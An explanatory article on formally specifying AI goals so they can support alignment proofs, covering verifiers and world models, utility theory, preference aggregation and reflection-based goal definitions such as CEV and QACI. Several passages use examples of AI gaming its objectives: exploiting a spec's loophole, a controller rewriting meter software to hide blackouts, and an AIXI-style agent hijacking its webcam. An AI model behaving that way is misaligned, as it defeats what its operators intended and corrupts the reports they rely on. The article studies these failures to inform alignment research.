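# Formally specifying intended goals as the foundation of an AI alignment guarantee

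## What a guarantee about an AI's goals consists of

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, or in accordance with human values. Most work on it is experimental, with developers training a system, testing it, and correcting its faults. A smaller body of research aims for something stronger, a mathematical proof that a system has a stated property, as engineers already have for some aircraft controllers. Such a proof requires a precise statement of the property. For a program that sorts a list, this takes one line: the output holds the same items as the input, in ascending order. There is no accepted formal statement of goals such as "do what the overseers intend" (the overseers being the people the AI system serves) or "benefit humanity", and researchers disagree about whether one is possible.

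The case for wanting a proof before deployment rests on failures that nobody can undo. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI for about two decades, argued in 2022 that developers must get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time a system is capable enough for its misbehaviour to kill everyone (an argument restated in the forum post *Do we have a plan for the "first critical try" problem?*). Tests only sample a system's behaviour and can miss the case that matters. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that ChatGPT was evaluated for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Having only one try may not mean that developers need a proof, though, and Yudkowsky himself does not argue that it does. His *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) describes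 a space probe that failed because fuel vapour built up over eleven months in weightlessness, which no test on Earth had reproduced, and concludes that guarantees lapse once deployment differs from testing. Others doubt the "one try" premise itself. Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, replies that people still learn from failures short of catastrophe and sometimes get complicated things right first time, as with the moon landing. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, argues that developers can adapt their safeguards step by step as models improve.

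### World model, specification, verifier

Suppose an AI operates a national electricity grid under the order "keep the power on, as the operators intend". Real projects are heading this way. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency funds a programme on AI with mathematical guarantees, and *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 thesis for the programme, lists balancing energy grids among its target domains. Researchers on *SAGEflex*, a University of Oxford project in the same programme, say grid operators are reluctant to adopt AI agents that learn by trial and error because they lack safety guarantees.

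Dalrymple and colleagues call their framework "guaranteed safe AI". It has three parts besides the AI itself, each defined as a mathematical function. The AI is a policy, π, which takes the history of what the system has observed and done and returns a probability distribution over its next action. On the grid, the observations include frequency, line loads and weather forecasts, and the actions are orders to power stations, batteries and switches.

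The world model, m, is a mathematical description of the system's surroundings. It takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and the next observation:

m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S))

Here S is the set of states, A the actions and O the observations; Δ stands for probability distributions over what follows it, and P for sets of those distributions. The model uses sets because engineers can be uncertain in two ways. If they know how often a transformer fails, one distribution is enough. If they don't know the odds, which economists call Knightian uncertainty, the model can include every distribution they consider possible, and the guarantee must hold under all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behavior the second way, because a model that accurately predicted each person would itself be a very powerful AI. The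 model instead lists a range of things people might do, and the verifier must cover the whole range.

The specification, ψ, precisely states the property the system must have. Formally, it is a function that takes a policy and a world model and returns a number between 0 and 1. For the grid, this number might be the probability, under the model, that no region loses its supply in the coming year. The verifier is an algorithm that computes this number or bounds on it. A guaranteed safe system consists of the policy, world model, specification and verifier, ⟨π, m, ψ, V⟩, provided that the verifier's result falls in a range that someone has declared acceptable, such as above 0.9999.

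Two features of ψ matter for goals. The first is that ψ takes the world model m as an argument, so a specification can refer only to what m contains. Without a world model, an engineer can still specify the system's outputs ("never open these two breakers at once") but not what happens as a result. If the model includes cables and power stations but leaves out hospitals, the engineer can't specify that hospitals come first. Similarly, a specification can refer to the operators' intentions only if the model includes them. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for such variables, including hypothetical ones, such as how a group of wise people would judge an outcome.

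The second is that a system can satisfy ψ completely. Dalrymple and colleagues require this to relieve optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly and how widely a system searches for outcomes that score highly. Much of AI safety research instead states goals as reward functions, which score a system's behaviour. The system learns to increase its total score, which may have no upper limit. For example, a controller told to "deliver as much electricity as possible" always has more to look for, but one told to "keep the yearly risk of a blackout below one in ten thousand" can reach its target and stop looking for improvements.

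Most of today's technical difficulty lies in the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read and check, and they count only the top three levels as strong. Ammann concedes that a direct proof that a neural network keeps a grid stable may be out of reach. The programme's alternative is a certificate, a compact mathematical object whose existence implies the property. The classic kind is a Lyapunov function, which gives every state of the grid a number that falls as the system moves, so the grid has to settle. Finding one may take a lot of computation, but checking it takes little. Nothing comparable exists for the most advanced general-purpose models. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a report with more than a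 hundred contributors, write that current methods cannot give strong assurances about how such systems behave.

Suppose the verifier succeeds all the same. What it has proved is a fact about m, and m is not the grid. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple calculation of what the proof is then worth. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, over n steps, then a policy that provably meets the specification in the model should meet it in the real world with probability at least

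(1 − ε)^n

The model has to hold at every step, so the probabilities multiply and the bound is (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.001 and n = 1000, that is about 0.37, and a controller that acts once a second takes a thousand steps in under seventeen minutes. Keeping the bound at 0.99 for a whole day would require an ε of roughly one in 8.6 million. The true probability of safety may be far higher than the bound, since a model can be wrong in ways that do no damage. One remedy is to keep n small. Dalrymple and colleagues propose deploying a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or hand over to a safe mode. On a grid, the safe mode would have to be a second controller, because operators cannot switch off the first one without a replacement.

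The formula has no term for the chance that ψ is the wrong specification, so reducing ε to zero would not change that risk.

### Eight levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues also rank kinds of specifications by how much safety each would give if people managed to build it. The grid examples in the right-hand column are illustrations.

| Level | Specification | On the grid |
| --- | --- | --- |
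| 0 | None | The operators trust the system |
| 1 | Human judges rate the system by intuition and preference | Engineers watch it run and give their opinion |
| 2 | A natural-language text that a black-box AI interprets | "Keep the power on, as the operators intend", with a language model as the reader |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited, tractable properties | Frequency stays within half a hertz of 50 |
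| 4 | A logical formula that uses neural networks for human concepts | "Every emergency gets a response within a minute", where a network decides what is an emergency |
| 5 | Formal parts that AI writes and people audit, joined together | Hundreds of small rules, each with an engineer's signature |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | A full definition of harm to anyone the grid affects |
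| 7 | A complete encoding of everything humans might want, in all contexts | Whatever anyone might want from the grid, or from anything else |

Designers of automatic controllers routinely write level 3 rules, for instance that a drone stays inside a safe region. AI companies now have documents, called names like "model specification" or "constitution", that set out how their models should behave. These are at about level 2 because they are written in natural language. "Benefit humanity" needs something like level 7, and Dalrymple and colleagues offer no method for reaching that level.

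They do sketch a piece of level 6, a formal definition of harm. It starts from a causal model, a set of equations describing which events bring about which others, and adds a utility between 0 and 1 for each outcome and a default utility that represents what is normal in the situation. An event causes harm if it brings about an outcome worse than the default and some alternative event would have led to a better one. Suppose the controller cuts off a district during a storm. If normal means uninterrupted supply, and another switching plan would have kept the lights on, the cut was a harm. If the modeller decides that some loss of supply is normal in a storm, the same cut may not count as one. Its proponents call the definition a starting point. It is logically clean, but it takes the utilities and the default as given, and people would argue about those.

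Specifying a whole system can be easier than specifying its components. Nobody can write down what it means for a self-driving car's vision network to recognise a pedestrian correctly, yet "the car does not hit anyone" is not hard to formalise. Similarly, an engineer can require that the grid keep hospitals supplied without saying anything about the network that forecasts demand. This helps with "keep the power on" but does much less for "as the operators intend", because there the top-level property is itself hard to specify. A designer might substitute a measurable proxy that usually goes along with the operators' approval, but Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such proxies tend to diverge from the real goal once a capable system optimises for them.

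### Verification and validation

Verification means showing that a system, or a model of it, satisfies its specification, here ψ. Validation means showing that the specification captures what its writers meant. Course slides from UC Irvine quote Boehm's 1984 definitions of the two terms and summarize them as the questions "Am I building the product right?" and "Am I building the right product?" Boehm's validation was a check on finished software. The sense that matters for goals is the one used by Casper and Mindermann, who apply the word to the specification, which must meet the needs of the user, the developer or society.

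If the grid's specification reads "no region loses supply for longer than one minute", a controller short of power could satisfy it by cutting off each region for fifty seconds in turn, all day long. The operators would be appalled, but further verification would not help them, because the proof contains no error.

Verification can be completed because a program of a few hundred lines can check a formal proof. People need to trust only that program, however long the proof and whoever or whatever wrote it. Validation compares a formal statement with an informal wish or understanding in people's heads, so there is no theorem to prove until someone has formalised that as well. Ammann writes that as proof search scales up, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them, and therefore wants tools that show people the edge cases and hidden assumptions in what they have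 written. Casper and Mindermann trace some cases of psychosis and suicide among chatbot users to specification and validation failures, including training that rewarded chatbots for saying what users approve of.

### Aligned with what

Validating a specification requires deciding what to compare it with. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six things that an AI system could align with: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests, and values. On the grid, each leads to a different controller.

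An AI that follows *instructions* does what the words require. Taken literally, "Keep the power on" justifies any expense or pollution. Gabriel cites King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and a game-playing agent that circled for points instead of finishing its boat race. An AI that follows *expressed intentions* does what the operators meant, which surely includes some regard for cost. According to AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, balancing supply and demand costs the UK's National Grid over £3 billion a year, and operators keep fossil-fuel plants on standby even when renewable power is available. Gabriel thinks intentions are a better target than instructions, but they can be misinformed or wicked.

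*Revealed preferences* are what people's behaviour shows they want. A designer could try to infer these from control-room records, but many different reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, a problem that Gabriel, following earlier work, calls degeneracy. An operator might keep large reserves because they dread blackouts, because they do not care about money, or because they cannot tell how close the grid is to failing, as AI Frontiers says of the people who run these systems. The records will also contain few real emergencies, when operators' preferences matter most. *Informed preferences*, what the operators would want if they were rational and had the facts, might well favour smaller reserves. But nobody can observe these preferences, because no operator is fully informed, and Gabriel adds that a rational and well-informed person can still want to do harm.

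*Interests* are what is objectively good for people. For a grid, those people would have to include its customers, so the specification needs a rule for trading one person's good against another's and a decision about whether future people or animals count. *Values* cover what the system morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it. In a power shortage, that might mean cutting off a factory before a poor district. Gabriel favours principles of this kind but admits that it is unclear which ones to choose and who has the right to choose them.

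The two goals at the start of this section refer to different entries in the list. "Do what the overseers intend" refers to intentions, which are facts about the minds of a few identifiable people. "Benefit humanity" refers to everyone's interests, or to their values if "benefit" carries a moral sense. If a government told its grid operators to black out a rebellious province, a system that met the first specification would do it, and one that met the second would presumably refuse. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) presents the same problem as a choice between serving only the user and also considering other people.

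One goal can also include the other. Gabriel notes that a person may instruct an AI to "do what is best for everyone", in which case the intention itself refers to values. The first goal therefore looks simpler to formalise, provided its specification can refer precisely to what the overseers have in mind and leave the meaning of "best" to them. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, observes that "intention" can mean an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence, or an outcome the person would have endorsed, and that unless someone fixes the intention independently of the result, almost any harm can afterwards pass as unintended. For the grid, someone must therefore decide before the system runs which operators' intentions count, at what moment, and in which of these senses.

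## Writing the goal as a utility function

A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Economists and AI researchers use it to state goals largely because of a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. By this theorem, if someone's preferences are consistent in a precise sense, some utility function represents all of them. If the grid operators' preferences met that condition, one function could stand for "keep the power on, as the operators intend", even in situations nobody had thought to list.

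### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The theorem concerns lotteries, which assign a probability to each possible outcome. "Run the lines close to their limit tonight" is a lottery with a small chance of a national blackout. A person's preferences between lotteries must satisfy four axioms:

- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: someone who finds p at least as good as q, and q at least as good as r, finds p at least as good as r.
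- *Continuity*: if p is better than q and q is better than r, then a gamble that almost certainly gives p and otherwise r is better than q, and one that almost certainly gives r and otherwise p is worse than q.
- *Independence*: if p is better than q, then a given chance of p, with r otherwise, is better than the same chance of q, with r otherwise.

For any such person there is a utility function u such that they find p at least as good as q exactly when p has at least as high an expected utility:

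EU(p) = Σ p(x) · u(x), summing over all outcomes x

The proof constructs the utility function u by assigning 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability p at which the person is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and taking a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. Suppose a grid operator considers uninterrupted supply the best outcome and a national blackout the worst, and is indifferent between an evening of local cuts and a gamble with a 98% chance of uninterrupted supply and a 2% chance of a blackout. The local cuts then have utility 0.98. We can use this to work out the operator's preferences in choices they were never asked about. Running the grid with a 1% risk of blackout has expected utility 0.99, so the operator prefers it to the local cuts, but a 5% risk has expected utility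 0.95, so they prefer the cuts.

The function is unique up to scale and shift. If u represents someone's preferences, so does αu + β for any positive α and any β, and no other function does. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way.

The axioms do not help anyone choose the preferences. An operator who enjoyed blackouts could satisfy all four and would have a valid utility function. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object that expected utility theory explains how to pursue one's preferences, but not which preferences are acceptable. They add that any behaviour, even doing nothing, maximises some utility function. Real preferences may also violate the axioms. In the Allais paradox, the best-known case, many people's choices between gambles violate independence.

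### A machine-checked definition of alignment

Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, wrote out the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Li then used it to define aligned preferences for an AI system, the kind of statement that an alignment proof would need. The definition mainly requires that the AI's preferences satisfy the theorem's axioms, defer to clear human preferences, and avoid catastrophe.

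The definition leaves most of the meaning of "aligned" to its user, who has to supply the set of outcomes, a test for which outcomes are catastrophic, and the human preferences. For the grid, that means listing everything that could happen, deciding whether a two-day blackout in one city is a catastrophe, and writing down what the operators want. Lean accepts any relation between lotteries as "human preferences", and the definition doesn't require that relation to match what real people prefer.

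The clauses that Li filled in differ from Li's explanation. According to the explanation, if people prefer p to r whenever they prefer q to r, for every r, then the AI should prefer p to q. The printed code swaps p and q in the condition, so if p is a blackout and q is uninterrupted supply, the AI must rank the blackout at least as high as the supply.

The safety clause has a different fault. It requires that for any lottery with some chance of catastrophe, there is some lottery the AI finds at least as good. Every lottery is at least as good as itself, so the clause excludes nothing. Changing "at least as good" to "better" would help only a little, since the clause would then require only that the AI's favourite outcome not be a catastrophe.

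The printed continuity axiom is also too strong, because it applies even when p and q are equally good. If p and q are the same lottery, it requires some gamble between p and something worse to be better than p, which independence rules out. The axioms as printed therefore contradict each other unless the AI is indifferent between all outcomes, including full supply and national blackout.

Lean accepts all of this because it only checks whether proofs follow from definitions. Checking whether the definitions match anyone's intentions requires validation. Each of these mistakes takes about a line to fix, but filling in the blanks is much harder.

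### What the symbols refer to

A designer could not fill them in by questioning the operators. The theorem's construction needs an indifference probability for each outcome, and a grid of a hundred districts, each with or without power, has about 10³⁰ outcomes. In practice the designer would write a formula, such as this one for a year of operation:

U = − Σᵢ wᵢ · Lᵢ − c · M

| Symbol | What it must refer to | What the controller might have instead |
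| --- | --- | --- |
| i | Everyone who depends on the grid | A list of metered accounts |
| Lᵢ | Minutes in which customer i has no usable electricity | Interruptions that i's meter reports |
| wᵢ | How much the operators mind a minute lost by i | A priority list that someone drew up years ago |
| M | The money that running the grid costs | Payments the control room makes |
| c | How much lost supply the operators would accept to save a pound | A figure from a planning document |

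The easiest way to give the symbols meaning is to define them by the right-hand column. Lᵢ is then whatever the meter reports, and a controller that searches widely enough could raise U by changing the meters' software so that they never report an interruption.

This problem affects any utility function that takes only observations as its input. A standard example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, which maximises a reward signal it receives as input. Someone who wanted AIXI to make diamonds might reward it for seeing pictures of them. LessWrong's *ontology identification* explains that this fails because AIXI would build something that took over its webcam and showed it such pictures. Daniel Dewey also rejected simple reward maximisation in his 2011 paper "Learning What to Value", which LessWrong's *value learning* summarises. He proposed an agent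 that considers all possible utility functions, weighted by how probable each is.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) instead defines utility over states of the world, as described by a model that the agent learns from its observations and actions. If the controller changes the meters' software, its observations change, but an accurate model still shows a district without power, so the controller gains nothing. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard compares this with people watching a film, who update their picture of a make-believe world rather than the real one. He showed that the approach works in simple examples but did not prove that it works for any broad class of agents. It also depends on identifying which parts of the learned model represent customers and electricity.

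### Diamonds and changing ontologies

The difficulty remains even when the goal is simple and involves no human values. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* poses the problem of specifying a program that, given an unphysically large computer, would create as much diamond as possible. It defines the amount of diamond precisely, as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, where a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons. The utility of a history of the universe is the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded this way.

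In a thought experiment on LessWrong, programmers know about atoms but not about anything smaller. Their AI considers only universes made of indivisible atoms, in which carbon is object type 6, and its utility function counts type-6 objects bonded to exactly four others. Our universe is not among the AI's hypotheses. The simplest of them that fits the results of quantum experiments is a universe containing a gigantic computer, made of indivisible atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the AI's webcam. The AI would then try to make diamonds in the imaginary world around that computer, and its utility function would give no value to the real carbon in front of it.

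A sensible agent would decide that "carbon" had meant nuclei with six protons all along. LessWrong calls this step utility rebinding and offers no general formula for it. The step isn't purely technical, because the new description raises questions that the old one could not. For example, physics doesn't settle whether the goal's "carbon" includes carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon. LessWrong compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, once we know that chimpanzees have some of the mental abilities of people and lack others. If the AI is unsure, it could ask its programmers, but it would first have to find "the programmers" in its new description of the world too.

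An agent's ontology is the set of states and objects it uses to describe its surroundings. An ontological crisis occurs when the agent replaces its ontology and its goal no longer has a clear meaning. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) proposes a formula for small cases. The paper translates each state s of the new ontology into a probability distribution φ(s) over states of the old one. If U is the original utility function, the new utility of s is U(φ(s)), the average of U over that distribution. A search program chooses φ, along with a translation in the other direction, so that each model reproduces the other's predictions about movements and sensor readings as closely as possible.

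His test case is an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. It starts with a model of four cells and then learns that there are five. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the old model to the same end of the new one and split the new middle cell almost equally between the two old inner cells. The right-hand end kept a utility of 1 and every other cell got 0, as most people would expect.

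The example is favourable because the agent's sensors recognise the right-hand end directly. If the goal had been the cell next to it, the same translation would give 1 to the corresponding new cell and about 0.5 to the middle one, even though no programmer decided that the middle cell was half as good. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and notes that it is too slow for large ontologies.

A grid controller could meet the problem without any new physics. An old model might treat "the district is connected" and "the district has electricity" as one state. Once homes have solar panels and batteries, a district can lose its connection and still have electricity, so someone has to decide which of the two Lᵢ refers to. The framework of Dalrymple and colleagues avoids part of this problem because the verifier uses a world model that people write, whatever representation the AI has learned internally.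 The specification's terms keep their meaning as long as that model stays the same. But the grid changes, and engineers have to translate the specification each time they update the model.

### Combining many people's preferences

To "benefit humanity", a system needs a utility function that covers everyone. The usual starting point is a theorem that John Harsanyi proved in 1955. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present it, the theorem assumes that the AI and every person satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and that they all hold the same beliefs about what is likely. It also assumes that if everyone prefers one lottery to another, so does the AI. The AI's utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

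U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Each person's weight is the same for every outcome, but the theorem does not determine what the weights are. Harsanyi thought everyone's weight should be equal, because someone who did not know which person they would turn out to be should assign an equal probability to being each one.

Equal weights, however, are meaningful only if everyone's utility is on a common scale. Suppose the grid must cut off either Alice or Bob, and each gets a utility of 1 for keeping their supply and 0 for losing it. The sum is 1 either way. But Bob's preferences don't determine the scale of his function, so 10 and 0 represent them just as well, and with those numbers cutting off Alice gives the higher sum. A designer could give everyone a range from 0 to 1, but then if the worst loss Alice could suffer were her life-support machine and the worst Bob could suffer were his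 television, the two losses would count equally. Economists have long disagreed about whether utility measures welfare that can be compared between people or only represents each person's own preferences.

A designer might avoid the question by using only rankings, as elections do. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with two or more people and three or more options, no rule for combining rankings meets all of these conditions:

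- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings, and always produces a complete and transitive collective ranking.
- If everyone prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x above y.
- The collective order of x and y depends only on how each person orders x and y, and not on where they place other options.
- No one person's preferences always decide the result.

Majority voting fails the first condition. Suppose a grid has three regions and three plans for a winter shortage. The north ranks them A, B, C, the south B, C, A, and the west C, A, B. Two regions prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority voting picks no best plan. Harsanyi's sum escapes Arrow's result because it counts how strongly people prefer things. But Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the impossibility returns unless people's utilities can also be compared with each other. A specification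 of "benefit humanity" that adds up preferences therefore needs a scale for comparing people's utilities, which preferences alone cannot supply.

AI developers already combine people's preferences, often without deliberately choosing a rule. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that the usual way of training language models on many people's comparisons is equivalent to a Borda count, which gives each option points for its place in the ranking. Adding an unrelated option can change a Borda result, so it breaks Arrow's condition about other options. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) recommends the more cautious approach of ranking one option above another only where everyone agrees. Everyone might agree that a one-hour power cut is better than a national blackout, but they would not agree on who should lose power for that hour, so the ranking would leave those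 options unordered.

### Preferences with gaps

One person's preferences can also have gaps, which violate the completeness axiom, so no single utility function represents them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between staying in a democracy while at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Someone may prefer neither option without being indifferent between them, since adding a small sum of money to one option would not make them prefer it.

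The main argument that rational agents must have complete preferences is a "money pump", a series of trades that leaves the agent worse off. Suppose a planner cannot rank plan B against plan A or against A−, which is plan A at a higher price. Starting with A, the planner may swap it for B and then swap B for A−, and so pay more for the original plan. Thornley and Petersen reply, in work that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite, that to avoid this the planner only needs a rule against accepting anything worse than an option they have already turned down. The dispute is then about whether a rational choice may depend on past offers. For a specification, it matters more whether people's preferences are in fact incomplete, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments showing that they are.

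A goal that leaves some options unranked can still be specified formally. A designer can use a set of utility functions instead of one, and count p as better than q only if every function in the set ranks it higher. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) use this approach in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. They also prove that if a system forces people to choose between options they cannot compare, they will look irrational to it, because they may choose differently the next time. With a set of functions, though, a proof that the system makes the better choice covers only the cases where all the functions agree.

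A deeper objection is that values are not preferences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed et al., 2026) reviews 94 papers on value alignment and finds that most do not define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in. Two operators may both put hospitals first, one to save lives and the other because the law requires it, and their preferences will be identical until the law changes. Preferences also shift as people use a system. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that judging a system by whether it satisfies preferences cannot distinguish one that respects people from one that meets that standard by changing what they want.

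Defenders of utility functions have a good reply for narrow tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people are usually willing to trade their values off against each other within a particular context. Grid planners already do this when they put a price on each unit of electricity that customers fail to receive. A utility function can also score whole histories, so it can represent the value of keeping a promise, which a reward for each step cannot easily do. The reply is much weaker for "benefit humanity", which has no particular context. For general-purpose systems, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace preferences with the standards of a good assistant, and train systems on people's judgements of what such an assistant would do. That may well be a better description of what people want, but it is further from a formula that a verifier could use.

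## Defining the goal by what people would decide on reflection

A designer who cannot write down what people value could instead write down a process for finding out, and define the goal as whatever that process would return. For the electricity grid, the goal might be "whatever the operators would choose if they had all the facts and unlimited time to think". The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this strategy indirect normativity. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Tarleton, 2010) contrasts it with programming a particular moral theory into the machine, which would require first settling an old philosophical dispute.

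This strategy suits a formal guarantee because a definition can be exact even when nobody knows what it refers to. The 10³⁰th digit of π, for example, has a definite value, though nobody has calculated it. If a designer could define a person and a course of deliberation with the same precision, the person's conclusion would be just as definite, and a system could aim at it.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

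Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there. The diamond is actually in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred has decided on A but his *volition* is for B, since he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was.

The proposal extends this to everyone alive and to much harder questions. An AI would use what it knows about each person, perhaps including a complete readout of their brain, to work out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the person they wish to be, and had matured further in the company of others. It would then act on the wishes that agree.

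Three quantities affect how much a wish counts. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if they got one and complain if they didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as they are now. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Preventing something also takes less agreement than bringing it about. If our distant future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we cannot follow, the AI should not fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes.

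The AI would first work out which process humanity would want it to run, then replace itself with that process, which might not involve extrapolation at all. Yudkowsky concludes that the programmers' first version has to be good enough to answer this question but does not have to be perfect.

None of this is mathematics yet. Yudkowsky gives the definition "in poetic terms", describes the three quantities as ad hoc, and calls the step from a brain state to a volition "something complicated". Two days after writing the essay, he decided that the rules for weighing agreement might not belong in the first version. He also does not say how to find a human being in a physical description of the world, and instead assumes that a generally intelligent AI already has a model of each person and can learn to extrapolate from it.

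### A brain model with an unlimited computer

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, defines an AI's goal by what a simulated person would decide on reflection. The definition starts with H, a mathematical description of one person's brain. Someone records the brain's activity, and H is the model that a brute-force search through possible models would find to explain the recordings. The definition then connects H to T, an idealised computer, which could be a version of the programming language Python with unlimited memory, and lets the simulated person use it however they like. In *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, Christiano expects the person to begin by building somewhere pleasant to live, and then a community of colleagues, from copies of themselves or from people reconstructed out of simulated worlds. Eventually the process outputs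 a number U between 0 and 1, and the AI's goal is to make U as high as possible.

U is a strange target because it is a computation without inputs, which can only return one number. The AI can still affect that number because the people in the computation can work out what the AI does and choose the number accordingly. In the grid example, they might simulate a winter, see whether the controller kept the hospitals supplied, and output 0.9 or 0.1. The AI's program is then part of the calculation that determines U. If the AI chooses as though it were deciding what its program does wherever that program appears, better behavior goes with a higher U. Choosing this way requires an unusual decision theory. In the comments on Christiano's post, people also disagree about whether any real number could express everything the deliberators might want to tell the AI.

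The mathematics here covers the brain model, the computer and the number. The argument that H is a faithful model of the person and that the deliberation goes well remains informal. Christiano says that nobody should run an AI with this goal. He claims only that it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if a system pursued it without restrictions.

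*Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) had already identified a weakness in the search for H. Such searches usually prefer the simplest model, meaning the shortest program that reproduces the data. If the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the best model of a person's behaviour may be a simulation of the whole universe, which does not isolate the person. And if some agent with far greater resources is simulating the person, the search may find that agent instead of the person.

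*extrapolating values without outsourcing* argues that Christiano's definition leaves out the interesting part, how to extrapolate values, and instead formalises a way of handing the problem to a team of uploads, which are computer emulations of people. Christiano would probably accept this description, since he wrote that under the threat of catastrophe it makes sense to concentrate on survival and delegate the philosophy to someone with more time.

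### Finding a file instead of a brain

The question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI, comes from Tamsin Leake and her research organisation, Orthogonal. A question file appears on a person's computer, and some time later, perhaps a day, the person saves an answer file. The AI's goal depends on what the answer would have been if the question had been different. Leake and Persson's *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal* expresses this as a long formula.

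1. The formula covers every universe that a universal quantum computer could simulate, and gives more weight to those with shorter starting descriptions.
2. Within each universe, it covers pairs of programs, f and g, that could locate the question file. Program f splits the state of the universe into the file, b, and everything else, τ. Program g puts them back together. A pair counts only if f(g(b′, τ)) = (b′, τ) for every other file b′ of the same length. If a universe consisted of the digits 101100 and the file were the first two, f would return 10 and 1100, and g could build 011100, the universe in which the file reads 01. Simple, fast programs get more weight, as do altered universes that share more of their past with the original.
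3. The formula substitutes a new question, such as "return a good scoring of actions", and follows that universe forward.
4. It then locates the answer, which must begin with a signature, a long code that a deliberately slow calculation derives from the answer and the new question together.
5. It reads the answer as mathematics, namely a function that gives each of the AI's possible actions a score between 0 and 1. The AI takes an action that it expects to score well, averaging over all the universes and locations.

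The answer can call the same procedure with another question. A person with only one day can therefore pass notes to a hypothetical self who has a fresh day and who can do the same, for as many days as the problem needs.

The formula does not refer to any human being. According to *Orthogonal's formal-goal alignment theory of change*, this makes QACI easier than the diamond problem, because the formula only has to point at a string of bits that a person has causally affected, not at a physical substance. The drawback is that the formula gives all the power to the person in the interval, even if that person is an intruder who sat at the keyboard that day.

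Some pieces are still provisional. Leake and Persson mark their rule for combining scores with a question mark, because they might prefer a bargaining method that limits threats. They list conditions that the slow calculation for the signature must meet but do not choose a particular calculation, and they do not prove that the real file gets most of the weight. An earlier version, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, acknowledges that a program for extracting the file will return garbage in nearly every other universe, and relies on the hope that the few successes will outweigh the noise.

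### Working out who built the AI

In 2022 the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy proposed PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance), in which the AI has to find its users by itself. The AI's hypotheses describe both the physical world and the computations that take place in it, and they use sets of probability distributions, as Dalrymple and colleagues do in their world model. A precursor is an agent that could have prevented the AI from running by acting differently. The engineers who built the grid controller qualify, but other agents might too, so a classification step narrows the list to the kind of agent the designers want to serve.

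The AI then infers each remaining precursor's utility function from how exceptional the function makes them look. For a candidate U, let p be the probability that a randomly chosen policy would do at least as well by U as the person does. The weight of U is proportional to

2^(−K(U)) / p

where K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest program for U. A function that takes 20 more bits to write down must therefore make the person look about a million times more exceptional just to draw level. Without this penalty, the AI could explain anyone's behaviour by a function that rewards exactly what they did.

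Kosoy's theory defines agents, precursors and utilities mathematically. The classification step is less settled, since it needs a formal criterion for which kinds of agent count as users. PreDCA also assumes that every user has a utility function. It involves no imagined reflection, so the operators' utility functions must already include whatever the operators would have concluded after thinking longer.

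### Whether reflection settles down

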